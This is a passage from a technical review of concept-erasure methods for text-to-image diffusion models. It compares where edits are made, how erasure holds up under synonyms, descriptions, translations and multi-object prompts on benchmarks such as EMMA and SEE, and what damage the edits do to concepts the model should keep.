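Zheng and colleagues argue that erasure fails when a method trains on noisy images that differ from those the edited model later produces. Kumari and colleagues' method has this mismatch, because its training pictures come from the original model. When Zheng and colleagues followed the edited models step by step, that method's errors grew as generation moved away from the original model's path. Yet the mismatch did not make this erasure fail on reworded prompts, where the method left cats in only 1% of the pictures, the same as OPSD-Erase. Its general image quality was worse, with an FID of 30.44 compared with 27.77 for OPSD-Erase and 27.18 for the original model.

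The ESD-style edit on Z-Image is the only one that became much worse, from 14% to 52%. Zheng and colleagues combine English and Chinese prompts in the 52%. If the English ones stayed at 14%, the Chinese ones would have reached 90%, and the change of language would explain the whole increase. A Chinese prompt is closer to a synonym than to a rephrased sentence, because it replaces the word "cat" itself.

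OPSD-Erase produced cats for 0.5% of all the reworded prompts, and therefore for at most 1% of the Chinese ones. Training the denoiser's attention layers on English prompts can thus also erase a concept in Chinese, presumably because Z-Image's text encoder represents the two words for "cat" similarly. The ESD-style edit used the same encoder, so the encoder alone does not guarantee that erasure extends to Chinese. The training objective may explain the difference, but Zheng and colleagues do not specify which weights the ESD-style version trains. Using images from the edited model probably does not fully explain it, since the original ESD method does that too.

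## Descriptions that never name the concept

A description contains no name for the concept, unlike a translation such as the Chinese word for "cat". One description in *EMMA* begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail and a playful demeanor". Most people would picture a dog, although no word in it means "dog".

Stable Diffusion could turn a description that never says "dog" into a picture of a dog in two ways. The text encoder may produce vectors similar to those for "dog". Or it may encode only the separate features, such as fur, a tail and a posture, which the denoiser combines into a dog because it learned that combination from pictures. In the second case, nothing before the denoiser represents a dog, so an edit to the text side has nothing specific to remove.

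### What each update site predicts

An edit to the token embeddings should have almost no effect on a prompt that describes a dog with words like "tail" and "playful", because the prompt never uses the embedding for "dog". An edit to the text encoder's layers should work only if the encoder connects the description with dogs. Otherwise the edit would have to weaken "tail" and "playful", which would also affect prompts for cats and foxes.

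A cross-attention edit should have a partial effect. Suppose the vector for "tail" has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the vector for "dog". With λ = 0.1, the formula for closed-form edits gives "tail" 0.3/1.1, or 27%, of the shift intended for "dog". The word "tail" would keep most of its influence on the picture.

An edit to the non-cross-attention weights should do best, because a half-formed dog produces similar image features whatever the prompt. But classifier-free guidance reduces this advantage. Let δ_c be the change that the edit makes to the noise prediction under the prompt, and δ_0 the change under the empty prompt. Putting both into the guidance formula changes the final prediction by

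α δ_c − (α − 1) δ_0

If the edit responds only to words in the prompt, δ_0 is zero, and a guidance scale of 7.5 multiplies δ_c by 7.5. If it responds only to the noisy picture, δ_c and δ_0 are equal because both passes start from the same picture, so guidance doesn't amplify the change. ESD-u probably falls in between, since its image features also carry information from the prompt. Fine-tuning the whole denoiser could produce either kind of edit, so the edit's location alone is a poor predictor of how much guidance will amplify it.

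### How EMMA tests wording

*EMMA*, published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, tests whether erased concepts return under five kinds of prompt. It covers 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 logos and the seven unsafe categories of I2P.

- The name, as in "an image of cat".
- The name with a prefix attached, such as "cutecat" or "confidentTaylorSwift". Each concept has ten of these.
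- Ten synonyms or nicknames, such as "kitten" for a cat. Celebrities and artists have none.
- Five short descriptions of one sentence each.
- Five long descriptions, which expand the short ones.

ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions. *EMMA* generated 30 pictures per prompt and used a separate classifier for each domain to detect the concept. Some of the long descriptions may exceed CLIP's limit of 77 tokens, but that would affect the original and edited models equally.

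The team also checked whether people understand the descriptions. Four native English speakers read 94 of them and chose the matching concept from five options, two of which looked similar to the right one. They identified every object and logo, 93% of the celebrities and 80% of the styles. For unsafe content, they identified the concept from 79% of the short descriptions and 89% of the long ones.

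### Correcting for what the original model fails to draw

The benchmark's erasure score is the percentage of pictures in which the classifier does not find the concept. Even Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any edit gets 5.7 on object names and 23.2 on long descriptions, because it sometimes fails to draw the object. The raw scores therefore credit an eraser with failures that it did not cause. Comparing how often the two models draw the object corrects for this:

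surviving share = (100 − edited model's score) / (100 − original model's score)

MACE scores 98.6 on object names, so the edited model still draws the object in 1.4% of pictures. The original model draws it in 94.3%, so the surviving share is 1.4/94.3, or 1.5%. On long descriptions MACE scores 70.5, so the edited model draws the object in 29.5% of pictures, compared with 76.8% for the original, and the surviving share is 38%. The table applies the same calculation to all five kinds of prompt.

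| Prompt | Original model draws the object (%) | Surviving with MACE (%) | Surviving with ESD (%) | Surviving with UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 1.5 | 11 | 18 |
| Name with prefix | 76.1 | 3 | 12 | 17 |
| Synonym | 59.1 | 16 | 30 | 34 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 33 | 46 | 31 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 38 | 50 | 34 |

All three edits lose much of their effect when the prompt doesn't name the concept. After the ESD edit, the model still draws the object from long descriptions half as often as it did before.

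Adding a prefix to a concept's name hardly affects erasure. ESD's raw score rises from 89.7 on names to 91.0 on prefixed names, but only because the original model often fails to recognize words like "cutecat". A prefix can change how CLIP splits the name, much as a misspelling does, so this result agrees with Kumari and colleagues' finding that cross-attention edits work well despite small spelling changes.

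UCE is the exception to the steady decline. It does no worse on descriptions than on synonyms, although descriptions should overlap less with the target's text vector. It also preserved similar objects better than MACE and ESD did, so wider damage does not explain the result. The replacement concept may contribute, since UCE replaced a cat with an animal, MACE replaced it with the sky, and ESD used an empty prompt. But the methods differ in too many other ways to tell.

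The classifier adds some uncertainty to these scores. In a check on four objects, its labels had an average overlap with people's labels of 0.97 on the original model's pictures and 0.68 on the edited models' pictures. The overlap covers every object in a picture, so it does not show how often the classifier misjudged the target. The original model's pictures may also have been easier to label because they came from names alone, while the edited models' pictures came from both names and descriptions. The team's sample pictures of apples match the scores, with strong erasure on the name and failures on the descriptions.

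The benchmark also includes Kumari and colleagues' method and Forget-Me-Not, but neither did much to erase the objects. After Kumari and colleagues' method, the objects still appeared at 89% of the original rate when prompts named them and at slightly more than 100% when prompts described them. After Forget-Me-Not, they appeared slightly more often than with its own base model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, for both kinds of prompt. Because both methods largely failed on names, their results can't be used to judge how well erasure extends to other wordings.

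The training settings may explain the first of these failures. *EMMA* used the variant that trains the model to predict the actual noise added to anchor images, given the target prompt, and trained for 110 steps. Kumari and colleagues had found that this variant learns more slowly than their main method, and they generated its sample images after 200 steps.

### Styles, logos and unsafe content

For artists' styles, the raw scores greatly understate how much erasure weakens when the prompt is a long description instead of a name. MACE scores 96.4 on names and 93.1 on long descriptions, but the original model already scores 89.1 on those descriptions because it rarely produces the style from them. The table shows the corrected results, with the name first and the long description second in each cell.

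| Domain | Original model draws it (%) | Surviving with MACE (%) | Surviving with ESD (%) | Surviving with UCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 67.8 / 10.9 | 5 / 63 | 3 / 41 | 7 / 55 |
| Logos | 42.7 / 15.8 | 24 / 66 | 23 / 68 | 15 / 73 |
| Unsafe content | 52.9 / 39.4 | 35 / 88 | 37 / 74 | 71 / 85 |

The shares for styles and logos are less reliable than those for objects, because a few false detections matter more when the original rate is low. If the classifier wrongly found the concept in five of every 100 pictures from each model, removing those pictures would lower MACE's surviving share on long descriptions from 63% to 32% for styles and from 66% to 51% for logos, but only from 38% to 34% for objects.

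The sample pictures suggest that at least some of the effect is real. After the team erased Claude Monet with the four methods based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, his features disappeared from images prompted with his name, but some returned in images prompted with the descriptions. The Lexus logo reappeared with a short description and was ambiguous with a long one.

For celebrities, however, the original model scores 96.0 on short descriptions and 92.5 on long ones before any erasure, so only 4.0% and 7.5% of its pictures show a recognizable likeness. MACE, ESD and UCE all score above 97 on these prompts, but they had little to remove. The corrected shares are too unstable to be useful. Kumari and colleagues' method would appear to more than double the original rate on short descriptions, from 4.0% to 9.3%, even though it cut the rate for names by two thirds.

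The celebrity descriptions may also be poor prompts for a portrait. The team asked ChatGPT to base them on distinctive traits, career highlights or cultural impact. People can identify an actor from a list of roles, but such a list contains little information about the shape of a face. A description of the face might produce a better likeness, so the high scores do not prove that descriptions of people are harmless.

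### Which weights these erasers changed

*EMMA* describes MACE, ESD and UCE as edits to cross-attention. If that is right, its results show that cross-attention edits are less effective when a prompt describes the concept without naming it. They do not show that edits to other components do better, and the benchmark includes no eraser that trains the text encoder.

The supplement describes ESD as modifying the cross-attention layers, but it lists two trained-parameter counts for ESD, 44 million and 816 million. These add up to the roughly 860 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net, so they probably refer to ESD-x and ESD-u. The list doesn't show which count applies to which domain, so the location of the ESD edit in each domain is uncertain.

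If the team followed Gandikota and colleagues' advice, it may have used ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for some other domains. ESD's results for objects might then come from editing the non-cross-attention weights, and the rise from 11% to 50% would be evidence against the idea that editing those weights protects against descriptions. If the team used ESD-x throughout, the same rise would fit the view that cross-attention depends on wording. Comparing ESD-x and ESD-u directly on the same descriptions would settle whether the choice of weights matters here.

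Forget-Me-Not has a similar problem. In the supplement, the team reports fine-tuning its cross-attention layers but lists 866 million trained parameters, about the size of the whole U-Net. The figure for Kumari and colleagues' method is clearer because its 19.2 million trained parameters match the key and value projections in cross-attention.

### Evidence from other update sites

Researchers have mostly tested erasure methods that fine-tune other components on unsafe content or prompts that name the concept, so the gap left by the benchmark is hard to fill. Farashah and colleagues edited the text encoder, but their test prompts for erased artists and celebrities refer to those people directly. The edited encoder may well do worse on descriptions of them, as AdvUnlearn did on synonyms for animals.

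For nudity, results on I2P again show that editing the denoiser can work as well as editing the encoder. Zheng and colleagues report unsafe rates of 0.5% for OPSD-Erase, which edits the denoiser, and 1.7% for AdvUnlearn, which edits the encoder.

*SafeRedir* (2026) tests descriptions of nudity more directly, with prompts such as "a woman without clothes". It reports that even small changes of wording can get past existing erasers, and attributes this mainly to training that targets keywords. This supports the view that the wording used in training matters more than which component is fine-tuned. However, "without clothes" is close to a definition of "nude", so the encoder may connect the two much more easily than it connects a wagging tail with a dog.

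Some indirect evidence favours ESD-u. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) added patterns from the original model's activations to edited models. Erased objects generally returned more often after ESD-x than after ESD-u. But those patterns carry information about the object from the original model, and a description might not produce the same activations.

Pham and colleagues' descriptions of Mario are closer to what a user would write. One eraser trained only on his name blocked these descriptions almost completely, though the results do not isolate the effect of where the model was edited. CASE might also help with descriptions, since it builds its edit from activations instead of text vectors.

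### Whether a famous title is a description

A description can be hard to tell from a name. Kumari and colleagues report that a "distant" prompt can still produce an erased concept, and their example is "starry night painting", which still produces *Starry Night* after Van Gogh is erased. The prompt omits his name but contains the painting's title, which one of their ten test prompts for Van Gogh combines with his name.

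Taken literally, the title describes any painting of a sky full of stars. If the model responds with Van Gogh's composition, it is treating the title as a label for that one picture. Rewording the prompt would be a simple test of this. If "a painting of many stars over a village" produced an ordinary night scene while the title still produced the Van Gogh, the result would depend on the exact words.

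Someone who wants to remove an artist can collect the titles of famous works and add them to the training prompts, but they cannot collect every possible description, because users can always write new ones.

Many prompts mix visual description with words that act as second names for the concept. The *EMMA* description of Van Gogh's style mentions Arles, Saint-Rémy, starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees along with thick brushwork. Thick brushwork is a visual feature, but Arles and Saint-Rémy are places where he painted, and captions of his work often mention them. If a description still produces some of his style after erasure, part of that may therefore come from second names that the erasure training left out.

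Prompts that name the concept are even harder to separate from those that don't when the concept is a memorized picture, because a model can link many phrases to one image. For each memorized picture, Kumari and colleagues reworded the caption until they had five versions that reproduced it less than 30% of the time. They used these as anchor prompts, since an anchor that still produced the picture would have taught the model to keep producing it.

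## The concept in new scenes and combinations

A prompt such as "Grumpy Cat steering a sailing boat at sunset" contains the name used in the erasure training, so it should be easier to block than a description, but this isn't always the case. OPSD-Erase removed nearly all cats even when the prompts used new sentence structures. But when Pham and colleagues tested ESD trained on names alone, it was much less effective when the name appeared in a scene.

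### How the rest of the sentence changes the name's vector

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a likely cause in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, although they were explaining a different problem. Their method edits the key and value matrices, as UCE does, but restricts the change ΔW so that ΔW p = 0 for every protected text vector p. This should leave protected concepts exactly as they were, but erasing one of ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered recognition of the other nine by 2.4 percentage points on average.

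They attribute this to the text encoder's position codes and self-attention, which give the same word different vectors in different sentences. In "An image of Church", the vector at "Church" also contains a little information from the words around it. The vector that reaches cross-attention therefore differs slightly from p, and ΔW can change it.

The same reasoning applies to the target. Suppose a new prompt produces the vector c′ = a c + d, where c is the vector used to compute the edit and d is at right angles to it. The original matrix W would output a W c + W d. A closed-form edit with one target and a negligible penalty λ changes this to

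W′c′ = a v* + W d

The edit replaces the part along c and leaves W d unchanged. If both text vectors have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.8, then d has length 0.6. For "red bird", d may contain little more than redness, in which case the bird stays erased. But if d also contains something specific to red birds, the model may generate the bird again.

Word order matters too, because each token in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and the tokens before it. In "a red bird on a chair", "red" can move the vector at "bird" away from c. The vector at "chair" can also contain information about the bird, which an edit aimed only at the word "bird" would miss.

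UCE's official code computes the edit from only the last word piece of a name. When Zhang and colleagues used it to erase "golf ball", a classifier still recognized golf balls in 56% of the pictures. The code replaced "ball" with "sphere", but "golf" kept its vector, and a "golf sphere" still looked like a golf ball. Editing every piece of the name helped. They report a drop from 12% to 2% for golf balls, but their table gives 12% as the figure for cassette players, the other object they discuss.

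They also edited the embedding layer of FLUX, a newer model, where the vectors don't yet depend on position or context. Recognition of the other classes fell by only 0.6 points. This fits their explanation, but they changed the model as well as the edit's location, and the result concerns protected concepts rather than erased ones.

### Adding attributes and a second object

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested named objects with many combinations of attributes. Their benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation (SEE), covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, such as "car" under "vehicle". Each object has 64 prompts, which combine its name with up to three attributes (size, colour and material), as in "a small red wooden car". They generated four pictures for each of the 5,056 prompts.

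Saha and colleagues tested UCE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn, along with RECE, another closed-form edit to cross-attention. They list ESD among the methods that fine-tune cross-attention but do not say which variant they ran. The table shows how often CLIP detected the erased concept in images generated from three kinds of prompt, and how often it detected concepts that the model should keep. The averages for erased categories come from *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026).

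| Method | Part edited | Erased object and its variants (%) | Erased object beside another (%) | Members of an erased category (%) | Concepts to keep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 92.7 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 30.0 | 31.6 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 23.1 | 24.4 | 83.5 | 57.6 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 28.7 | 29.3 | 81.3 | 55.5 |
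| SPM | Adapters in the denoiser | 34.4 | 33.0 | 83.3 | 53.3 |
| ESD | Denoiser, variant not specified | 32.8 | 32.9 | 84.3 | 53.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 24.7 | 27.5 | 83.4 | 54.9 |

The erasure methods worked best on prompts close to the target. After UCE, RECE, MACE or SPM erased "cup", CLIP detected a cup in fewer than 10% of the pictures prompted with that word. Erased objects reappeared more often as the prompts added attributes. In one example, all the methods removed "bird", but the edited models still drew a red bird.

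The methods' average results do not group by the component they fine-tune. AdvUnlearn, the only method that trains the text encoder, ranks between RECE and MACE, which both edit cross-attention. Results also vary widely between objects. RECE has the best average, but variants of cars, couches and teddy bears still appeared in 68% to 73% of its pictures, compared with about 35% for UCE.

The test with a second object used prompts of the form "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". The extra object hardly affected erasure, and no method's rate rose by more than three points. The erased object comes first in these prompts, so the plant cannot change the vector at "couch". The result fits the account of context mixing, but it provides little evidence about scenes where other objects come before the name.

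After erasure, the erased object's attribute often moved to the other object in the prompt. When one eraser removed the couch, for example, the model drew two blue potted plants. The second object had the erased object's attribute in 35% of the original model's pictures, 52% after UCE and 61% after SPM, with the other methods between UCE and SPM. This is expected from the W d term, because an edit can remove "couch" and leave "blue" in the text vectors. Saha and colleagues report that size leaks most, but size words already applied to the second object in 55% of the original model's pictures. Colour leakage increased more, from 20% to between 45% and 51% across the four erasers they broke down by attribute.

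### Attention when erasure fails

Saha and colleagues also looked at where in the picture the model attends to the target's name. Before erasure, attention to the word "horse" concentrated on the horse. After erasure, it stayed concentrated when the horse was successfully removed, but spread over irrelevant regions such as the background when the horse still appeared. Methods that left the target in more pictures also had more scattered attention.

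If a horse appears where the model's attention to "horse" is low, something else must be contributing to it. Neighbouring text vectors could carry the concept, or the denoiser could complete a horse from image features already formed. A correlation across six methods cannot distinguish these explanations, and scattered attention may be only a by-product of how some methods change the keys.

Results also depend on whether the edits are made jointly or successively. For couches and teddy bears, the objects still appeared when Saha and colleagues erased the 63 attribute variants together. Erasing them one after another worked better, although models edited with RECE and MACE still generated couch-like objects. Saha and colleagues report no retention scores for this comparison, so the successive edits may work better partly because they damage the model more.

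### Erasing a category but not its members

SEE also tests whether a model still draws a car after "vehicle" has been erased. This is closer to testing a synonym than a new scene, because the prompt omits the erased word. In seven of the 11 categories, CLIP still recognized the category in more than 80% of pictures, whichever eraser was used. For vehicles, animals, food and furniture, the rates were between 88% and 97%, almost the same as before erasure.

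They fell to between 57% and 66% for "kitchen" and "indoor". But CLIP had to choose among the 11 category labels, and a fork is not a kind of kitchen, so some of the fork images may have counted as successful erasures because the kitchen in the background had disappeared.

The six methods' category averages are within three points of each other, so neither the encoder edit nor the cross-attention edits have a clear advantage. All six did much worse than the erasers that Amara and colleagues tested on animals, where erasing "dog" also suppressed many breeds. People seldom caption a picture of a car with the word "vehicle", so the model may connect "vehicle" and "car" less closely than "dog" and "poodle".

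ESD-u might do better. Training it on "vehicle" should produce half-finished images of cars and buses, so the changes to the image layers could affect those objects whatever the prompt calls them. SEE doesn't show whether this happens because it doesn't specify which ESD variant it tested.

Dai and colleagues developed HGSS, which extends Semantic Surgery, the method that edits text vectors during generation. HGSS looks up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that a poodle is a mammal. It then subtracts the direction of any word that belongs to the erased category. A separate rule prevents HGSS from treating the "bat" in "baseball bat" as a mammal.

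Members of erased categories appeared in 10.0% of the pictures with HGSS and 29.5% with Semantic Surgery. But both methods preserved only about 30% of the concepts they were supposed to keep. This test used a different set of concepts from the table, so that figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, it suggests that broad suppression may explain part of the improvement.

### Several erased concepts in one picture

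Most tests of erasing several concepts use prompts that each include only one of them. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) test two or three in the same picture. Their benchmark, CoME-Bench, has about 28,000 prompts that combine ten characters, such as Mario and Snoopy, with ten objects, such as a wolf and a train. A language model wrote the prompts, and FLUX generated three pictures for each. Ko, Kim and Lee kept a prompt only if a vision-language model found every target in all three pictures, to ensure that the original model can draw the combination.

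All the erasure methods in the comparison start from LoRA modules, which are small sets of added weights, each trained to erase one concept. The methods differ in how they combine the modules.

- For EraseAnything, Ko and colleagues averaged the parameters of the modules.
- They adapted MACE to compute new weights that reproduce each module's effect on simple prompts such as "a photo of Mario".
- Their own method, Mosaic, runs both the original model and each erased model during the first 21 denoising steps. It uses an erased model's prediction only in the parts of the picture where it differs clearly from the original model's.

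The table gives their success rates. As a rough benchmark, the last column shows how often all the targets would disappear if each module worked as well as it does alone and failures were independent.

| Targets in the picture | EraseAnything (%) | MACE (%) | Mosaic (%) | Expected from single erasures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 4.0 | 29.2 | 55.2 | 82 |
| A character and an object | 2.9 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 53 |
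| Two objects | 1.3 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 33 |
| Three characters | 2.6 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 74 |
| Three objects | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 19 |

Every method falls well short of the expected rate, so combining the edits loses much of the erasure. The expected rates are based on counting a success only when every target is erased, as the metric's description suggests. If the scores instead average over individual targets, the shortfall is even larger.

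For EraseAnything, the averaging itself probably explains most of the failure. A LoRA module changes a weight matrix by the product BA of two smaller matrices. Averaging the parameters of two modules gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each concept keeps only a quarter of its original edit when there are two concepts, and a ninth when there are three. The rest of the mix includes products that were never trained. These low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether EraseAnything can erase one concept in a crowded scene.

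The adapted version of MACE may suffer from context mixing, because it matches the modules on short prompts while the benchmark uses detailed scenes. MACE was designed for Stable Diffusion's U-Net, so the adapted version's scores here are poor evidence about the original method.

Some concepts were hard to erase even one at a time. On a subset of the benchmark, the module for Luigi succeeded in every picture, while the one for Mickey Mouse succeeded in 46.8%. Success rates for objects ranged from 88.4% for a Louis Vuitton backpack to 16.3% for a wolf. All these modules change the same layers, so the choice of layers cannot explain the differences.

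### Following the object or reading the sentence

An edit to the denoiser should be able to erase a concept in a new scene, because the denoiser processes the object where it forms in the picture. Ko and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the original and erased models' predictions at each position. The differences clustered around the target, especially in the early and middle denoising steps. However, they overlapped poorly with the target for some prompts, and an artist's style isn't confined to a single region.

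The modules in this experiment change query and key projections in FLUX's attention layers, so erasure can follow an object without changing weights that never read text. The denoiser already uses a name's key to locate where the word applies. The experiment does not test whether erasure with ESD-u would follow the object more reliably.

Denoiser edits may also disturb the rest of the scene. After MACE erased two characters, a vision-language model found 81% of the other things mentioned in the prompt, compared with 93% after Mosaic. With three characters erased, the figures were 70% and 90%. MACE applies its combined edit to the whole picture, while Mosaic confines each edit to a region, so the damage depends on how an edit is applied as well as where in the network it is made.

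An encoder edit has to detect the concept in the prompt, before there is an image, and the prompt may mention several other things. The limited evidence is encouraging. AdvUnlearn's rate rose by only 2.8 points when SEE's prompts added a second object. HiRM and even Kumari and colleagues' token-embedding edit also worked on new prompts that contained the concept's correct name.

In Dai and colleagues' tests of Semantic Surgery, the erased object appeared in 25.3% of the pictures when it was prompted alone and in 80.4% when the prompt added another object. For HGSS, the rate rose from 8.1% to 41.4%. Both methods calculate their edits from each prompt, and the added object may interfere with that calculation. The rate rose much less for AdvUnlearn, which suggests that the problem does not affect every text-side edit.

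None of these tests compares ESD-x with ESD-u in new scenes, and none puts HiRM or TEA in scenes as crowded as those in CoME-Bench. Reversing the order of the objects in SEE's prompts would be a simple next test. In "a potted plant and a blue couch", the words "potted plant" can change the vector at "couch". If context mixing causes the failures, ESD-x should erase the couch less often in this order than in the original, and the order should matter less for ESD-u.

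## Whether wider erasure is generalization or damage

A model that could no longer draw any animal would pass every test of whether it had forgotten cats. A low score on unseen prompts is therefore evidence of generalization only if the model can still draw the concepts it should keep.

### What wider erasure costs with ESD-u

Some of the first measurements of this side effect date from 2023, when Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each to erase one of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes, such as "golf ball" or "French horn". An image classifier recognized the erased class in 12.6% of the pictures, down from 78.2% for the original model. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

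The size of the loss depended on the target. Erasing "French horn" reduced accuracy on the other classes by 26 percentage points, while erasing "golf ball" worked almost as well and reduced it by about 10. ESD-u mostly failed to erase "church", and the attempt reduced accuracy on the other classes by 7 points.

Gandikota and colleagues did not test ESD-x on these classes, but Lu, Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a rough estimate of how much of ESD-u's advantage on synonyms comes from general damage. Recognition of the other nine classes was 86.8% after ESD-u and 97.3% after ESD-x, a ratio of 0.89. If the same extra damage applied to synonyms of the erased class, it would lower ESD-x's recognition rate on synonyms from 31.6% to about 28%. ESD-u's rate was 16.3%, so general damage would explain only about 3 of the 15 points between them. The estimate is too low if the damage is worse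 for concepts close to the erased class, which an average over nine classes would hide.

A stronger edit also reduces accuracy on ordinary objects more, even when the same weights are fine-tuned on the same training word. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase "nudity" and raised the guidance strength η from 1 to 3 and then to 10. The share of nudity removed rose from 83% to 88% and 92%, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 14% and 34%. Raising η from 1 to 10 therefore roughly halved the remaining nudity but made the loss of accuracy about five times as large.

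Common quality measures can miss this damage. When η rose from 1 to 3, the loss on objects doubled, but the CLIP score on everyday captions stayed at about 0.159.

### Training the whole U-Net can break it sooner

Another early experiment, in *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), compared fine-tuning the whole U-Net with fine-tuning only its cross-attention layers. Both versions used a few pictures of the target to train the U-Net to lower its cross-attention scores for the target's name. Their settings were the same except for the number of steps.

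Both versions could erase concepts, but training the whole U-Net tended to ruin the model's pictures in fewer steps. For some concepts, such as broccoli, the model broke down before the erasure was complete. The evidence is sample pictures, with no scores for either version.

At the same learning rate, updating the whole U-Net probably changes the model more per step than updating a small part of it. Kumari and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a learning rate for each site. The objective may matter too. An attention score depends on image features as well as text, so whole-denoiser training can lower the score by distorting features used for every prompt. The loss has no term to discourage this, and adding one might make whole-denoiser training less destructive.

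### Damage to similar objects and to composition

*EMMA* measures retention on five concepts similar to each target and on a larger random set. The table shows how often a classifier recognized these concepts.

| Model | Part edited | Similar objects (%) | Random objects (%) | Similar styles (%) | Random styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 94.5 | 94.4 | 68.7 | 67.5 |
| ESD | Denoiser, variant uncertain | 74.6 | 87.8 | 20.0 | 31.3 |
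| UCE | Cross-attention | 86.0 | 93.4 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 79.4 | 91.6 | 58.1 | 62.4 |

Measured only on random objects, ESD's damage would appear to be 7 points instead of 20. With "apple" erased, all three methods tended to produce orange-coloured pictures without a recognizable orange when prompted for the fruit "orange". The update site doesn't determine retention, since UCE and MACE both edit cross-attention, but UCE kept more of the similar objects and MACE kept far more of the similar styles.

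An edit can also damage other concepts without reliably erasing the target when prompts word it differently. ESD harmed similar objects the most, but long descriptions still produced the erased objects more often after ESD than after UCE. Forget-Me-Not lowered recognition of random objects from 92.9% to 75.0% but did not make the target objects appear less often.

A different kind of damage appears when a prompt combines several things, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (*Erasure or Erosion?*, 2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the edited models on harmless prompts of this kind. They also removed the nudity from 200 nudity-related I2P prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man", and scored how well the pictures matched the new text.

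They group the erasers only roughly by location, so the table's locations for ACE and EraseDiff come from *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026). The locations for the other methods come from earlier sections.

| Method | Part edited | Nudity removed (%) | Two-object prompts drawn correctly (%) | Match to harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 | 35.1 | 0.273 |
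| SPM | Adapters in the denoiser | 59.0 | 32.3 | 0.265 |
| ACE | Cross-attention | 99.5 | 34.3 | 0.233 |
| UCE | Cross-attention | 93.5 | 26.8 | 0.268 |
| Receler | New layers after cross-attention | 95.0 | 25.8 | 0.262 |
| MACE | Cross-attention | 89.5 | 24.2 | 0.173 |
| ESD | Denoiser, variant not specified | 93.0 | 24.0 | 0.248 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 100 | 19.9 | 0.097 |
| SalUn | Selected denoiser weights | 100 | 3.5 | 0.070 |
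| EraseDiff | U-Net | 100 | 0.3 | 0.020 |

EraseDiff and SalUn removed all the nudity but could barely draw two objects in the same image. SalUn often drew repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls. It also had the lowest nudity rate in the HiRM team's comparison on I2P. Together these results suggest that part of that low rate came from damage to the model.

AdvUnlearn often left out the first object in a prompt, although its FID was close to the original model's (18.48 versus 17.87). The text encoder processes every prompt, so an edit there can also do broad harm.

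The worst results come from edits that can change many of the U-Net's weights, which fits what Zhang and colleagues saw. But these methods also use different objectives, and ACE removed almost as much nudity with little loss on two-object prompts.

### The argument that related concepts limit every eraser

Wang and colleagues argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. They record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net, halfway through denoising, and average it over the image to get one vector per prompt. The vectors of all prompts that produce a horse form the region for "horse". The regions of related concepts can overlap.

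The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's region that overlaps with other concepts' regions when all the regions are slightly enlarged. Wang and colleagues estimate it at 0.27 for "castle", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.89 for "dog".

- If a vector moves by a distance D, the probability of drawing the concept changes by at most L × D, where L is a constant.
- Successful erasure moves every vector in the target's region by at least some minimum distance, and this also holds in the enlarged margin.
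- A random prompt for some other concept falls in the overlap with a probability of at least κ.

Suppose the original model always draws a horse when asked, and the edited model does so with a probability of at most ε. The first assumption then requires each horse vector to move by at least (1 − ε)/L. Prompts for other concepts that fall in the overlap move at least as far. If γ is an upper limit on the average movement over all prompts for other concepts, then

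γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

Wang and colleagues estimate L at 0.174. With ε = 0.05, the target's vectors have to move by at least 5.5. The average prompt for another concept then moves by at least 4.9 if the target is "dog" and 1.5 if it is "castle". Any edit that changes the part of the model's internal space that dogs share with other concepts also affects those concepts.

The third assumption is doubtful. The theorem averages over all other concepts equally, and the main experiments use a list of 64 others. Wang and colleagues found that five of them overlap with "dog" and describe the overlap with the rest as negligible. In that case, only about 8% of random prompts (5 in 64) could fall in the overlap, but the proof requires 89%. The argument is more plausible for the neighbours alone. Even then, κ measures how much of the dog region the neighbours cover, while the proof depends on how many of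 the neighbours' prompts fall inside that region.

The bound also concerns movement inside the network rather than failed pictures. The first assumption limits how much a given movement can change the picture but doesn't require any change, so a prompt for a donkey could move inside the network and still produce a donkey.

### Whether the limit depends on the update site

According to Wang and colleagues, the theorem applies to any eraser because the proof does not use the location of the edit. They argue that the trade-off depends on how broadly an edit moves the target's vectors.

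However, the constant L may depend on where the vector is measured. An edit to later layers could change the image while hardly moving the measured vector. L would then have to be large, which makes the bound weak. Wang and colleagues use L to account for changes elsewhere in the network. But they estimated it by changing prompts in the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with an edited one.

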